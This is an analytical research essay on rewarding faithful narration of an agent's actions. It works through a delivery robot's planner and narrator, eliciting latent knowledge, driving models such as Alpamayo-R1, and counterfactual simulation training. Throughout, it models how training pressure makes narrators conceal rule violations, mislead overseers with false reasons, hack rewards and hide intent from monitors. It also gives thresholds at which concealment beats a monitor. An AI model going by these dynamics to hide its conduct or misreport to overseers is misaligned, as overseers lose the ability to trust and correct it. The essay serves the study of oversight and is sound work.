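
The top row is the one to worry about, because a reward that would repair a jointly trained agent makes a frozen planner's narrator conceal. The expected reward shows why. If the planner produces behavior *b* with probability *P*(*b*), and the narrator then writes text *t* with probability *N*(*t* | *b*),

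expected reward = Σ_b *P*(*b*) Σ_t *N*(*t* | *b*) *R*(*b*, *t*)

To stop taking cuts, the planner has to lower *P* for trips that include one. Freezing the planner fixes every *P*(*b*), at least when the narrator writes after the trip, so all the training pressure that would have changed the route acts on the text instead.

Freezing the narrator and training the planner creates a different danger. The honest narrator above missed ten cuts in 100. If the missed cuts have something in common, such as going through a back alley that isn't on the narrator's map, the planner can avoid the deduction by making all its cuts there. The log would then lose its value even though nobody had trained the narrator.

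When reporting scores best, as it does with Δ at 2, the robot still cuts through, but the overseers read about it and can act. Raising the penalty for a reported cut from 1 to 3 points would make stopping score better than reporting, but the robot will conceal the cut if the penalty for concealment is still 1.5. It will stop only if both penalties exceed Δ.

Δ also differs from trip to trip. Going round costs little when the robot has time to spare and a lot when it is running late, so a single penalty can stop the cuts on easy trips and drive them out of the log on the others. Hochberg's model has this pattern. A successful agent earns a reward of 1, and the penalty withholds it from cheating that a monitor detects. Cheating costs the agent *k*, and hiding it costs a further *c*. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d_O* and concealed cheating with the lower probability *d_K*.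 Concealed cheating then pays more than open cheating when

*d_O* − *d_K* > *c*

On a task the agent cannot do honestly, the penalty eliminates cheating only if *d_K* also exceeds 1 − *c* − *k*. If *c* and *k* are both 0.05, the monitor must catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. On tasks the agent is confident it can do, honest work earns more reward, and the penalty restores honest work.

The model covers two remedies that don't depend on catching so much cheating. If developers remove the reward for cheating whether or not anyone detects it, the agent gains nothing by hiding it. The robot's operator could do this by closing the pedestrian area on the planner's map, or by scoring every delivery as if it had taken the permitted route's time. Developers can also reward the agent for reporting that a task cannot be done honestly, and check some of the reports. The robot might earn points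 for announcing before it leaves that it cannot arrive by noon without crossing the closed area. That reward has to exceed what the agent would earn by cheating and concealing it.

Penalties sometimes reduce the misconduct itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained a language model with a penalty for detected cheating, and raising the penalty cut its total rate of cheating on a separate set of programming problems from 38% to 15%. The penalty trained the same model that acted, so that model could learn to cheat less. The effect also depends on how strongly the training optimizes for the reward. *CoT Monitoring* reports that agents rewarded partly on whether a monitor approves of their reasoning behaved better under light optimization but hid their intent under heavy optimization.

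### Two reporters that earn the same approval

The audit calculations rely on a position log of what the robot did. Often no such record exists, and graders can only compare the narration with what they believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this situation using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and a search picks actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would still look good. But to forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge means training another component, the reporter, to tell people what the predictor represents.

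Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, the translator answers that it is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

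The robot's planner, which has a world model, corresponds to the predictor, and its narrator corresponds to the reporter. Suppose overseers check 1,000 entries, one per trip, and approve each entry that agrees with their own belief about the route, which they form from the arrival time and the front camera. They are right about 960 trips. On the other 40, they believe the robot went round the closed area, but it crossed a stretch that looks like an ordinary street. A narrator that translates the planner's state gets 960 approvals, and one that simulates the overseers gets 1,000. If the overseers had been right every time, both would have got 1,000. The translator can therefore tie with the simulator but never beat it, however many approvals are collected.

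Better labels help to some extent. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. An engineer could likewise steer the robot through the closed area in ways that ordinary overseers would miss. A narrator that simulates an ordinary overseer would get those trips wrong and lose reward. But the narrator could instead simulate an overseer careful enough to check for every trick an engineer might think of. It would then get those trips right, but would still fail on a trick that no person understands.

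That counterexample comes from a search for methods that work in the worst case, including for systems far more capable than a delivery robot. An operator who only wants to know the route can read it off the position log and reward the narrator for matching it. The problem is more pressing when the operator wants to know the planner's reasons. The position log would look the same whether the planner crossed the area because it was running late or because it had an outdated map.

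Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems about what they call an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, then every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. No existing narrator comes close to earning that reward under all conditions. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the result is weaker. A training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator, and nothing in the feedback can rule it out. The theorem gives no estimate of how likely this is, and it leaves open methods that look inside the model as well as at its answers.

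Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty, reporting what the system believes, from truthfulness, reporting what is true. If the planner's map wrongly marks the pedestrian area as open, the entry "Took an open street" is honest but false. An audit that treats it as concealment could teach the narrator to stop relying on what the planner represents.

Two proposals try to give the translator an advantage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters that respond to what is really happening. Its example is a pair of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can answer differently. For the robot, the pair would be a trip round the area and a trip through it that look the same to the overseers. Rewarding any difference between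 the two entries would not be enough, because a narrator could earn the reward by varying an irrelevant word.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model how good it is for each answer. In deployment, the model is asked for answers fit for an ideal evaluator. The robot's entries could carry labels such as "graded from arrival time" and "graded from the full position log". This should help with questions about the route, because the narrator has seen the better grading for those. For questions that no grader could check, the method relies on the narrator generalizing from the evaluators it has met to an ideal one, but simulating the best of those evaluators would fit the training data equally well.

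### Information left out and information never received

In informed decoupling, the narrator receives the planner's information, or can work it out from its inputs, but writes text that does not reflect it. In uninformed decoupling, the narrator's inputs lack that information, so its text could not depend on it under any reward. Overseers read the same log in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies.

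Suppose the narrator receives only the address, and the planner takes Mill Street on 90% of trips and cuts through on the other 10%, regardless of the address. If the operator rewards the narrator for naming the right route, its best policy is to write "Took Mill Street" every time. Its account is then completely decoupled from the planner's choice of route, even though there was no pressure to look good.

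Audits with heavy deductions do no better. Over 1,000 trips, a narrator that never reports a cut loses 100*αq* points on average. It cannot tell which trips to report, so its alternative is to report a cut every time, which loses 1,000 points. Reporting every time loses fewer points only when *αq* exceeds 10, which at a 5% audit rate requires a deduction of more than 200 points. The narrator would then report a cut after every trip, and 900 of the 1,000 reports would be false. Giving it the planner's route solves the problem without changing the reward.

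A narrator may lack only some of the information it needs. The explaining model in *Translate Policy to Language* does not see the decision, but it receives the preceding states, actions and rewards. It can often infer the decision from these, but it would have to guess when the policy could plausibly have chosen more than one action. Similarly, the robot's narrator might infer a cut when the robot arrives six minutes too early, but not on days when light traffic would explain the time equally well.

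Christiano and colleagues take a model to know that its answer is wrong when it claims that an event did not happen but correctly predicts the event's observable consequences. By the same criterion, the robot's narrator is informed if it denies a cut but predicts an arrival time that only a cut makes possible. Its earlier reports are also useful evidence. In the worked example, it reported 90 cuts before approval training, so it had the information about those 90, and its later silence about similar cuts needs another explanation. It may have been uninformed about the ten it missed from the start.

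Engineers can also turn a narrator that withholds the route into an uninformed one, by removing the route from its inputs and keeping the change because the alarms stopped. The narrator is then no longer withholding the route, because the operator is withholding it from the narrator.

### If training stops short of the best-paid account

All these calculations find the narration that earns the most reward, but a real training run may end long before the narrator learns to produce it. The narrator may start with honest habits, the difference in reward may be small, and the narrator may seldom write the silent entry that would earn more. Cundy and Gleave found that models can be honest after training even when undetected lies earned the most reward. This happened when the detector caught nearly every lie, when training used a fixed set of responses and so allowed little exploration, or when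 a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting copy.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how fast an idealized learner shifts between outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that the narrator stays silent about a cut, and *g* the reward gap in favor of silence. With only two possible entries, their result reduces to

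d/d*t* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*g*

The right-hand side is small when the gap is small or silence is rare, but it is never negative. Solving the equation gives the time until the narrator conceals half of the cuts. Reaching that point from 1% silence takes about 8 times as long as from 10%, and from 0.1% about 76 times as long. If the gap is one tenth the size, each of these times is ten times longer.

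A reward can reinforce a silent entry only if the narrator writes one, but a training run contains so many drafts that even a rare kind of entry may appear. If each draft has a 0.1% chance of being silent and the narrator writes eight independent drafts about each of 100 cuts, the chance that at least one is silent is about 55%. Hochberg found that very rare concealment did not always spread within a simulated run, even though it earned the highest reward.

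The drift penalty can change the destination as well as the speed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. With *λ* again for the penalty's strength,

final probability of an entry ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / *λ*)

The honest narrator initially omits 10% of cuts. With a gap of one point and *λ* at 1, training raises that to 23%, so it still reports most cuts. With *λ* at 0.02, training multiplies the odds of omission by e⁵⁰, and the narrator omits practically every cut. Even a narrator that began by omitting one cut in a million would omit 99.8% of them at a *λ* of 0.05. Shrinking the gap works better than starting with a more honest narrator. At a gap of 0.01 and a *λ* of 0.02, omissions rise only from 10% to about 15%, and more training doesn't raise them beyond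 that. Without the penalty, the same small gap would only have delayed near-total omission.

An engineer can therefore reasonably expect the log to stay informative after a short run with a small gap, an honest starting copy and a strong pull towards that copy. But the conflict in the reward remains, and an honest result from one run is weak evidence about a longer run or a more capable narrator. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to discover which lies go undetected, and they note that recent training recipes for reasoning models use ever weaker pulls towards the starting copy. Their models had also been trained for honesty before the experiment, but a narrator built from couriers' logs would not have been.

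## Rewarding narration that reads well or agrees with the action

Developers who want better explanations from a model usually reward text that a person or another model approves of, that resembles an explanation written in advance, or that agrees with the action. Approval and similarity scores usually aren't based on any evidence about what the planner did, so after the planner does something disallowed, a false explanation can score as well as a true one, or better. An agreement score is based on such evidence, but it covers only the part of the planner's behavior that the check compares with the text.

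### Approval from people or models

People who rate an explanation judge what they can read, and a model can change its wording a great deal without changing the decision behind it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers prompted a language model to explain its predictions neutrally, somewhat persuasively or extremely persuasively. Text analyses confirmed that the three sets differed in persuasiveness, and the extreme set contained exaggerated and manipulative language. The experiment involved no training on ratings, but if a prompt alone can produce such texts, training on ratings could easily reinforce them when raters prefer them.

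Few studies examine explanations trained for approval. The closest work is probably *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), which studies preference optimization, a way of training a language model to favor responses that people, or a reward model standing in for them, score highly. The model's input contained a useful cue, but the set-up discouraged the model from using it. On average, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that did not acknowledge the cue. The reward model received only the text, so it could not distinguish responses that ignored the cue from responses that used it without mentioning it.

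A rater who reads the robot's log is in the same position. The shortcut saves six minutes but crosses the pedestrian area, which the rule forbids, so an entry that mentions the shortcut looks worse than one that doesn't. The rater's preference means that the best-scoring entry scores higher than the best accurate one, though this doesn't prove that training will remove the mention.

The problem is where the preferences come from, since the same training method can use better ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. It prefers the explanation that counterfactual tests of that reward model support, regardless of a reader's opinion.

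### Similarity to a reference explanation

A grader can compare narration with a reference explanation, but whoever writes the reference can't look up the true reason for the model's decision. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fully faithful explanations are unavailable and builds substitutes. It uses feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, to find the words that most influenced a model's classification. It then turns those words into an example explanation for training. These references may be wrong, but they are based on the model's own decision.

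Reference explanations for driving models usually describe someone else's decision. The training set in *Alpamayo-R1* pairs 700,000 video segments with short explanations of what the recorded driver did and why. Human annotators wrote some of them, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote others. During reinforcement learning, a large reasoning model grades the driving model's new text using the latest camera image and the reference, but not the path the driving model has just predicted. It gives a 5 if the behavior and its causes fully match the reference, and a 0 if the text is unrelated to the reference or contradicts it. If the recorded driver slowed for a cyclist, the driving model can earn a 5 by writing that it is slowing for the cyclist, even if its own path speeds up.

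The references also leave out the conduct that a monitor most needs to know about. Human annotators discard segments that show illegal or unsafe driving before they describe the rest. That makes sense for teaching a model to drive, but it means the references never describe a violation. If the robot's operator collected references only from permitted trips, they would often include "Took Mill Street around the closed area" but never "Crossed the closed area to save time." A truthful entry about crossing the closed area would then get one of the lowest grades.

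NVIDIA's researchers tested this grade as the only reward. They started with a small, half-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1 that had already learned from the reference explanations. The table compares the results with those for two fuller rewards. An agreement score of 1 would mean that text and path always matched.

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement of text and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
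|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the reasoning grade | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for grade and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for grade, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

With the grade alone, the texts grew much closer to the references but matched the model's own paths less often, falling from 0.62 to 0.53. This is probably the closest published measurement of a reward for good-looking text weakening the link between text and action. The fall is modest, and the paper gives no range across repeated runs. The reward also updated weights that produce both text and path, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a separate narrator. The model had no violation to hide, and its text moved towards the recorded driver's reasons without a matching change in its path.

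### Adding agreement to the reward

Alpamayo-R1's full reward has two more terms. For the agreement term, a program converts the predicted path into basic motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It searches the text for the intended behavior and gives 1 if the two match in speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. It also gives 0 if it cannot find a recognized driving decision in the text, so the model cannot earn this reward with vague text. The trajectory term penalizes squared distance from the recorded driver's path, collisions with obstacles, and jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes.

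Adding the agreement term raised agreement to 0.85 without lowering the reasoning grade. Average path error also fell, from 2.12 to 1.92 metres, although this version had no trajectory term. A likely explanation is that the grade pulled the text towards the recorded driver's decision, and the agreement term then pulled the path towards the text. So some of the improvement in agreement seems to have come from changes in the driving.

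The agreement term doesn't check the reasons given in the text. If the path slowed down, "slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the parked van" would get the same score, because the program compares only motions. The term also may not compare the text with the path the car follows, because reinforcement learning scores the language model's own path, while the action expert produces the one used for driving. If the two paths differ, the text can agree with the scored path and still contradict what the car does.

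Agreement between the text and the path also doesn't show that the text influenced the path. Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of two models, a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained without reinforcement learning and Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with it. They found only weak coupling between text and path in both.

Rewards of this kind may also damage a model's understanding of traffic. Chembu and colleagues measured the largest loss on causal questions in Alpamayo-1.5 and the smallest in OpenREAD, another driving model. They associate large losses with rewards that tie reasoning to familiar paths, and small losses with rewards that grade answers separately from the action.

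That explanation remains a hypothesis, because it rests on four driving models that differ in more than their rewards. Alpamayo-1.5's score is also suspiciously low, at 36.9% correct when random guessing would get 45.8%. The benchmark counts any answer it cannot parse as wrong, so some of the apparent loss may come from answers in the wrong format.

### Five checks from the camera image to the path

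A text can name the right manoeuvre after describing a scene that isn't there. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore check the steps before the manoeuvre as well. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies its next move and picks two decisions from a fixed list, one for speed and one for steering. It then outputs 24 points that trace its path over the next six seconds. They check whether five pairs are consistent:

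- the camera image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the decisions
- the decisions and the path
- the justification and the path

The last check is useful because a decision from a fixed list can be broad enough to fit paths that the justification rules out. For example, if the justification describes coming to a full stop and the listed decision is "yield", a path that only slows down could fit the decision but contradict the justification.

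To automate the checks, Foutter and colleagues assembled 40,000 records, each with an image, a text and a path. A quarter contained explanations that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for recorded drives, and a quarter contained the driving model's own outputs. In another quarter, the researchers replaced one field with the same field from a different record. In the last quarter, they had Gemini insert a contradiction. Gemini then judged the consistency of every record. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check and excluding ties.

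They used these labels to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, as a critic. Its balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent cases equal weight, was 87% overall on 250 held-out annotations. It was lowest, at 78%, for the justification's link to the scene.

For each check *e*, the critic estimates the probability *P_e* that the pair is consistent. The reward for the text adds the logarithms of the five probabilities:

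text reward = Σ_e ln *P_e*

Under this sum, one clear failure lowers the reward sharply. The reward is about −0.53 if all five probabilities are 0.9, but about −4.65 if four are 0.99 and the fifth is 0.01. The total reward also subtracts the average path error in metres, and adds 1 point if the output has the required format or subtracts 10 if it doesn't.

Foutter and colleagues trained five versions of the model from the same starting point, using about 100,000 driving scenarios and no drift penalty. The first was rewarded only for path accuracy. The second was rewarded according to an off-the-shelf model judge, which compared its text, decisions and path with a reference and graded them on Alpamayo-R1's scale from 0 to 5. The third was rewarded for text that raised the probability it assigned to its own path. The fourth was rewarded when it gave its path a higher probability after its own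 text than after texts implying a different manoeuvre. The fifth was rewarded for both path accuracy and the judge's grade.

The table gives results on roughly 20,000 scenes from Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States. Gemini judged consistency. The first column of percentages shows the share of outputs that passed every check, and the next three show results for individual checks.

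| Reward | All checks | Image and description | Decisions and path | Justification and path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Model judge | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Text that predicts the model's own path | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 38.0% | 5.55 m |
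| Own text compared with swapped text | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% | 4.20 m |
| Path accuracy and critic | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

The critic produced the most consistent outputs, but path error was about 15 centimetres, or 4%, higher than when only path accuracy was rewarded. On about 15,000 held-out American scenes, the six models ranked in the same order for overall consistency.

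The reward for path accuracy did not depend on the text, yet overall consistency rose by almost 16 points. Most of the gain came from the checks that involve the path. Agreement between justification and path rose from 43.2% to 59.1%, while agreement between image and description rose by less than four points. The starting model's paths were about six metres off on average, so it had probably often described a sensible manoeuvre and then failed to carry it out. Once the paths improved, the same kind of text matched them more often.

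The model judge raised agreement between image and description from 48.0% to 76.9%, more than the critic did. The references described the scene, so matching them would make the descriptions more accurate. The critic did better on the checks that involve the path. It was least reliable on the two checks that involve the scene, which suggests its errors carried over into the model it trained.

Rewarding text for predicting the model's own path left the text less consistent than before. This is a weak test of prediction-based rewards, because the formula barely distinguishes text that helps a lot from text that helps slightly. It sums the gain in log-probability over all 24 path points, multiplies it by 10, and applies tanh, which levels off at 1. A total gain of only 0.3 already gives a reward of 0.995, so most outputs in a group could get nearly the same reward, leaving training little basis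 for preferring one over another. The predictor was also the driving model itself, so the text didn't need to mean anything to another reader.

### Testing the Pinocchio result

Gemini wrote the explanations that the starting model learned from, labelled the data that trained the critic, and judged the final outputs. If Gemini tends to accept some kind of inconsistent text, the critic would learn to reward it and the final measurement would count it as an improvement. The comparison with human annotators offers limited reassurance because it used records made before reinforcement learning, which can produce texts that exploit a grader's errors. Such texts would be rare in the earlier records. A better test would be to have people rate a few hundred final outputs without knowing which reward produced them.

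A shared bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. Rewarding path accuracy alone, with no text grader, improved consistency, and the model judge, which was not trained on Gemini's labels, produced a 30-point gain. The critic's 3.9-point lead over the model judge is less certain, because the consistency figures come from a single trial and a small preference shared by Gemini and the critic could account for a difference of that size. The test used 20,000 scenes, so chance in the choice of scenes is not a concern.

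The instructions to Gemini count a justification as consistent with the path if it is too vague to make a definite claim about movement. A model could therefore improve its score by replacing "brakes to a stop" with "proceeds with caution". Counting the definite claims in the model's justifications before and after training would show whether this happened. Alpamayo-R1's cruder rule guards against this vagueness by giving a score of zero to text without a recognizable decision.

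The paper defines the second check as a comparison between the scene description and the justification, but the labelling prompt told Gemini to ignore the description and compare the justification with the camera image. The description and the justification can each seem plausible given the image and still contradict each other, so the labels don't directly test whether the two are consistent.

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to unexpected dangers. They used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 of the German scenes and to judge the responses. The model trained with the critic produced text and a path that fitted both each other and the hazard in 5 scenes (7.6%), compared with 3 (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but if two equally good models shared eight successes at random, a split at least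 this uneven would occur about seven times in ten. The models trained with path accuracy alone and with the model judge also had 3 successes each.

The result is somewhat stronger when only the paths are considered. The critic's model changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 10, but these two models differ in much more than their rewards. A fairer comparison is with the model rewarded only for path accuracy, which changed its path appropriately in 16 scenes. The difference of five scenes could easily be chance. Every model failed to give a full response in more than nine scenes out of ten, so the test provides little evidence that consistent text makes driving safer in rare situations.

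Even perfect consistency would not show how the model chose its path. Foutter and colleagues prove that if a model really decides through its text, the text must pass all five checks, provided the checks are error-free. They also point out that passing doesn't prove the model decided this way, since it can compute its path without using the text and still write text that fits. They tested only predicted paths and did not let the model drive, so the tests don't cover the results of its choices.

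### Agreement for a separate narrator

None of these experiments trained a separate narrator to agree with a planner, so the following claims about the robot are inferences. An agreement score can rise because the text changes to fit the action, because the action changes to fit the text, or both. Freezing either component rules out one of these changes. If the planner is frozen and the narrator writes after the trip, only the narrator's log entry can change. Scoring that entry against the robot's position log then rewards the narrator for reporting the route accurately.

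If the planner learns from the agreement score and the narrator is frozen, only the planner can adapt. This helps when the text describes the right action, but it can do harm when the text is wrong. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) examined cases in which an earlier driving model, MindDrive, produced a stated decision that contradicted its planned path. Compared with expert driving, the text was wrong in 71% of these conflicts and the path in 13%. A planner trained to follow such text could become more consistent with it but drive worse.

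Commit2Drive reduces this risk by taking its training decisions from expert driving. Each decision is to stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate, together with a target such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule sorts paths into the same four categories, so that a path ending below 0.5 metres per second, for example, counts as a stop. The team first trains the part that states the decision, then freezes it and trains the speed planner. For each scene, the planner is trained on every safe and legal decision, so it cannot get the right path from the scene alone. Without this training, the share of moments at which the stated decision contradicted the plan rose from 2% to 25%, compared with 8% when the team removed only the dedicated consistency losses.

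On a subset of ten simulated routes, the stated decision contradicted the complete model's plan at 1.8% of moments and what the car then did at 52.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the car repeatedly revising its path, so that its actual movement combines parts of many successive plans. The consistency training covered only the current plan. For SimLingo, another driving model they measured, the figures were 49.3% for the plan and 21.0% for the executed motion, so agreement with the plan is a poor guide to agreement with what the car does.

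For the robot, this means the check has to use the completed trip. A narrator could write "Going round by Mill Street" when that was the plan, and the planner could switch to the closed area two minutes later. A score based on the plan would give the entry full marks, even though the position log would contradict it. Commit2Drive's check also covers speed but not steering, so it wouldn't detect the wrong turn. Narration can become inaccurate about anything the operator leaves out of the comparison without lowering the score.

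Vague entries need special care if the operator rewards agreement with the position log and also keeps the monitor's one-point penalty for mentioning a crossing of the closed area. Suppose agreement earns one point. The table shows an entry's total score after the agent cuts across the closed area, depending on how the check treats entries that name no route.

| Entry after a cut | Total if vague entries pass | Total if vague entries fail |
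|---|---|---|
| "Crossed the closed area to save time" | 0 | 0 |
| "Took Mill Street around the closed area" | 0 | 0 |
| "Delivered on time, no incidents to report" | 1 | 0 |

If vague entries pass, increasing the reward for agreement doesn't help, because the vague entry gets the same increase as the truthful one and avoids the monitor's penalty. If vague entries fail, doubling the reward for agreement puts the truthful entry one point ahead of the other two. The operator could require every entry to list the streets the robot used, and give zero to any entry that leaves one out.

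That would keep the narrator's account of the route accurate, but the narrator could still give a false reason for taking it. Suppose the planner crossed the closed area to save time. "Crossed the closed area because police had blocked Mill Street" matches the position log as well as "Crossed the closed area to save time" does. If the monitor excuses trips made on police instructions, the false explanation scores higher. To tell which reason is true, the operator has to find out whether the planner would still have crossed the closed area if Mill Street had been open.

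## Rewarding narration that lets a reader predict the planner

An engineer can check the reason given for a cut by rerunning the planner on the inputs from that trip with one change, such as Mill Street being open. Counterfactual prediction turns such experiments into an accuracy reward. A reader, usually another language model, reads the log entry and predicts what the planner would do in an altered situation. The engineer runs the planner in that situation to get the right answer, and the narrator earns the improvement over a reader who has not seen the entry:

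reward = share of correct predictions with the entry − share of correct predictions without it

### One trip and four altered situations

Suppose the robot was late and cut through the closed area to save time, although Mill Street was open. The engineer reruns the planner in four altered situations, all with Mill Street open. The reader knows the map and the rules but not the route, and without an entry it expects the robot to obey the rules. The last three columns show what the reader predicts after reading a true entry, an entry with a false route, and an entry with a false reason.

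| Altered situation | What the planner does | Prediction without an entry | After "Crossed the closed area to save time" | After "Took Mill Street around the closed area" | After "Crossed the closed area because police had blocked Mill Street" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area open to robots | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Area closed, and so crowded that crossing is slower | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |
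| Area closed, robot late for another address | Crosses | Goes round | Crosses | Goes round | Goes round |
| Area closed, robot ten minutes early | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |
| Correct predictions | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Reward | | | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Asking what the robot would do if the area were open or crowded doesn't distinguish between the entries, because in both situations the robot does what a robot that obeyed every rule would do. The whole reward therefore comes from the third situation. "Delivered on time, no incidents to report" would also earn nothing, since it leaves the reader's expectations unchanged. A reward for agreement with the position log needs a special rule to give that entry nothing.

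The score without the entry is the same for every draft about a given trip, so subtracting it doesn't change which draft scores highest. Comparing the two scores does show whether the narration helps at all, and which situations leave room for it to help.

The operator can also show the reader the route, so that the narrator is rewarded only for the reasons it gives. The reader then knows that the robot crossed the closed area, but not whether it crossed because it was late or because its outdated map marks the area as open. The fourth situation separates these explanations, because a planner with the outdated map would cross even when the robot was early.

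### Getting the answers from the planner

A separate planner suits this reward because an engineer can change one item on its map and run it again without involving the narrator. If the planner is frozen, its answers stay valid throughout the narrator's training, so the engineer can store and reuse them. When a language model explains its own behavior, stored answers can go out of date. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that training a model to explain itself can change its behavior, in which case it learns to explain an earlier version of itself.

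Marking an area as open takes one edit, but adding a crowd requires camera images realistic enough that the planner responds to the crowd and not to flaws in the picture. A planner that searches at random may also choose differently each time it runs. Karvonen and colleagues dealt with similar randomness in language models by sampling 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing a behavior if the behavior's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15, and they discarded the cases in between.

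If the narrator writes first and the planner reads its text, each rerun needs new narration, and the answer depends partly on the narrator being trained. The reward is therefore cleanest when the narrator writes after the trip.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this idea to language models that reason in writing before choosing between two answers. The method has five steps. They carried out the first once and repeated the other four for up to six rounds:

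1. They paired each question with an altered version. In one set of experiments the original contained a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the altered version left it out. In another set, a language model wrote a related question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most.
2. The model answered both versions.
3. A second language model read the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicted the answer to the altered version. It also made a prediction without the reasoning.
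4. If the reasoning had led to a wrong prediction, the model in training rewrote it, up to ten times, until the reader predicted correctly. For planted cues, the instructions told the model to state the cue's influence explicitly.
5. An update made the successful texts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely, with weights that depended on whether the reasoning had helped or misled the reader.

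Gains were large in tests with planted cues. The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, a monitor reading the model's reasoning detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Qwen3-235B, a larger model, also improved on kinds of cue that were absent from its training, and a score combining detections with false alarms rose from 35% to 70%.

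The training made the models more open about the cues but not more resistant to them. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and gave reasons that didn't mention her opinion. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view, and then gave the same answer as before. Similarly, an operator with a frozen planner wants the narrator to give a true account of conduct that training can't change.

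Rewriting was also much faster, bringing the combined score to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning on the same reward took more than ten. Rewriting could help with a narrator that almost never admits a cut, because ordinary sampling would rarely produce an admission to reward. The operator could produce one by showing the narrator the position log and having it rewrite its entry.

The method helped much less on altered questions written by a language model, raising the reader's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came entirely from the model's answers becoming more predictable rather than from its reasoning. A frozen planner would rule out this effect. Hase and Potts also found that training on questions with planted cues did not help with model-written ones, or the reverse.

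Training also helped less with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. It raised the combined score on these only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer. A sign that closes an area to robots is also a reason against an action, so a narrator might have similar trouble learning to report when such a sign influenced the planner. But Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly, in which case the wording of the cues may be the problem.

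### Explanations that misled strong readers

Planted cues are convenient because the researcher already knows the likely cause of the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes nobody had planted. An investigator model read responses to real users' prompts, picked out surprising behavior and edited the prompts to find what produced it. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

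The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to write explanations like the investigator's. They then asked five reader models to predict the effects of edits to other prompts. The Qwen models' explanations did not help the readers before training. After training, they helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

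The smaller model seems to have learned to cite an obvious cause whether or not it was the real one. On moral questions where the user had stated an opinion, it said the opinion had influenced its answer in 84% of the cases where that was true and 82% of the cases where it wasn't. A narrator that admitted a cut after nearly every trip would be just as uninformative.

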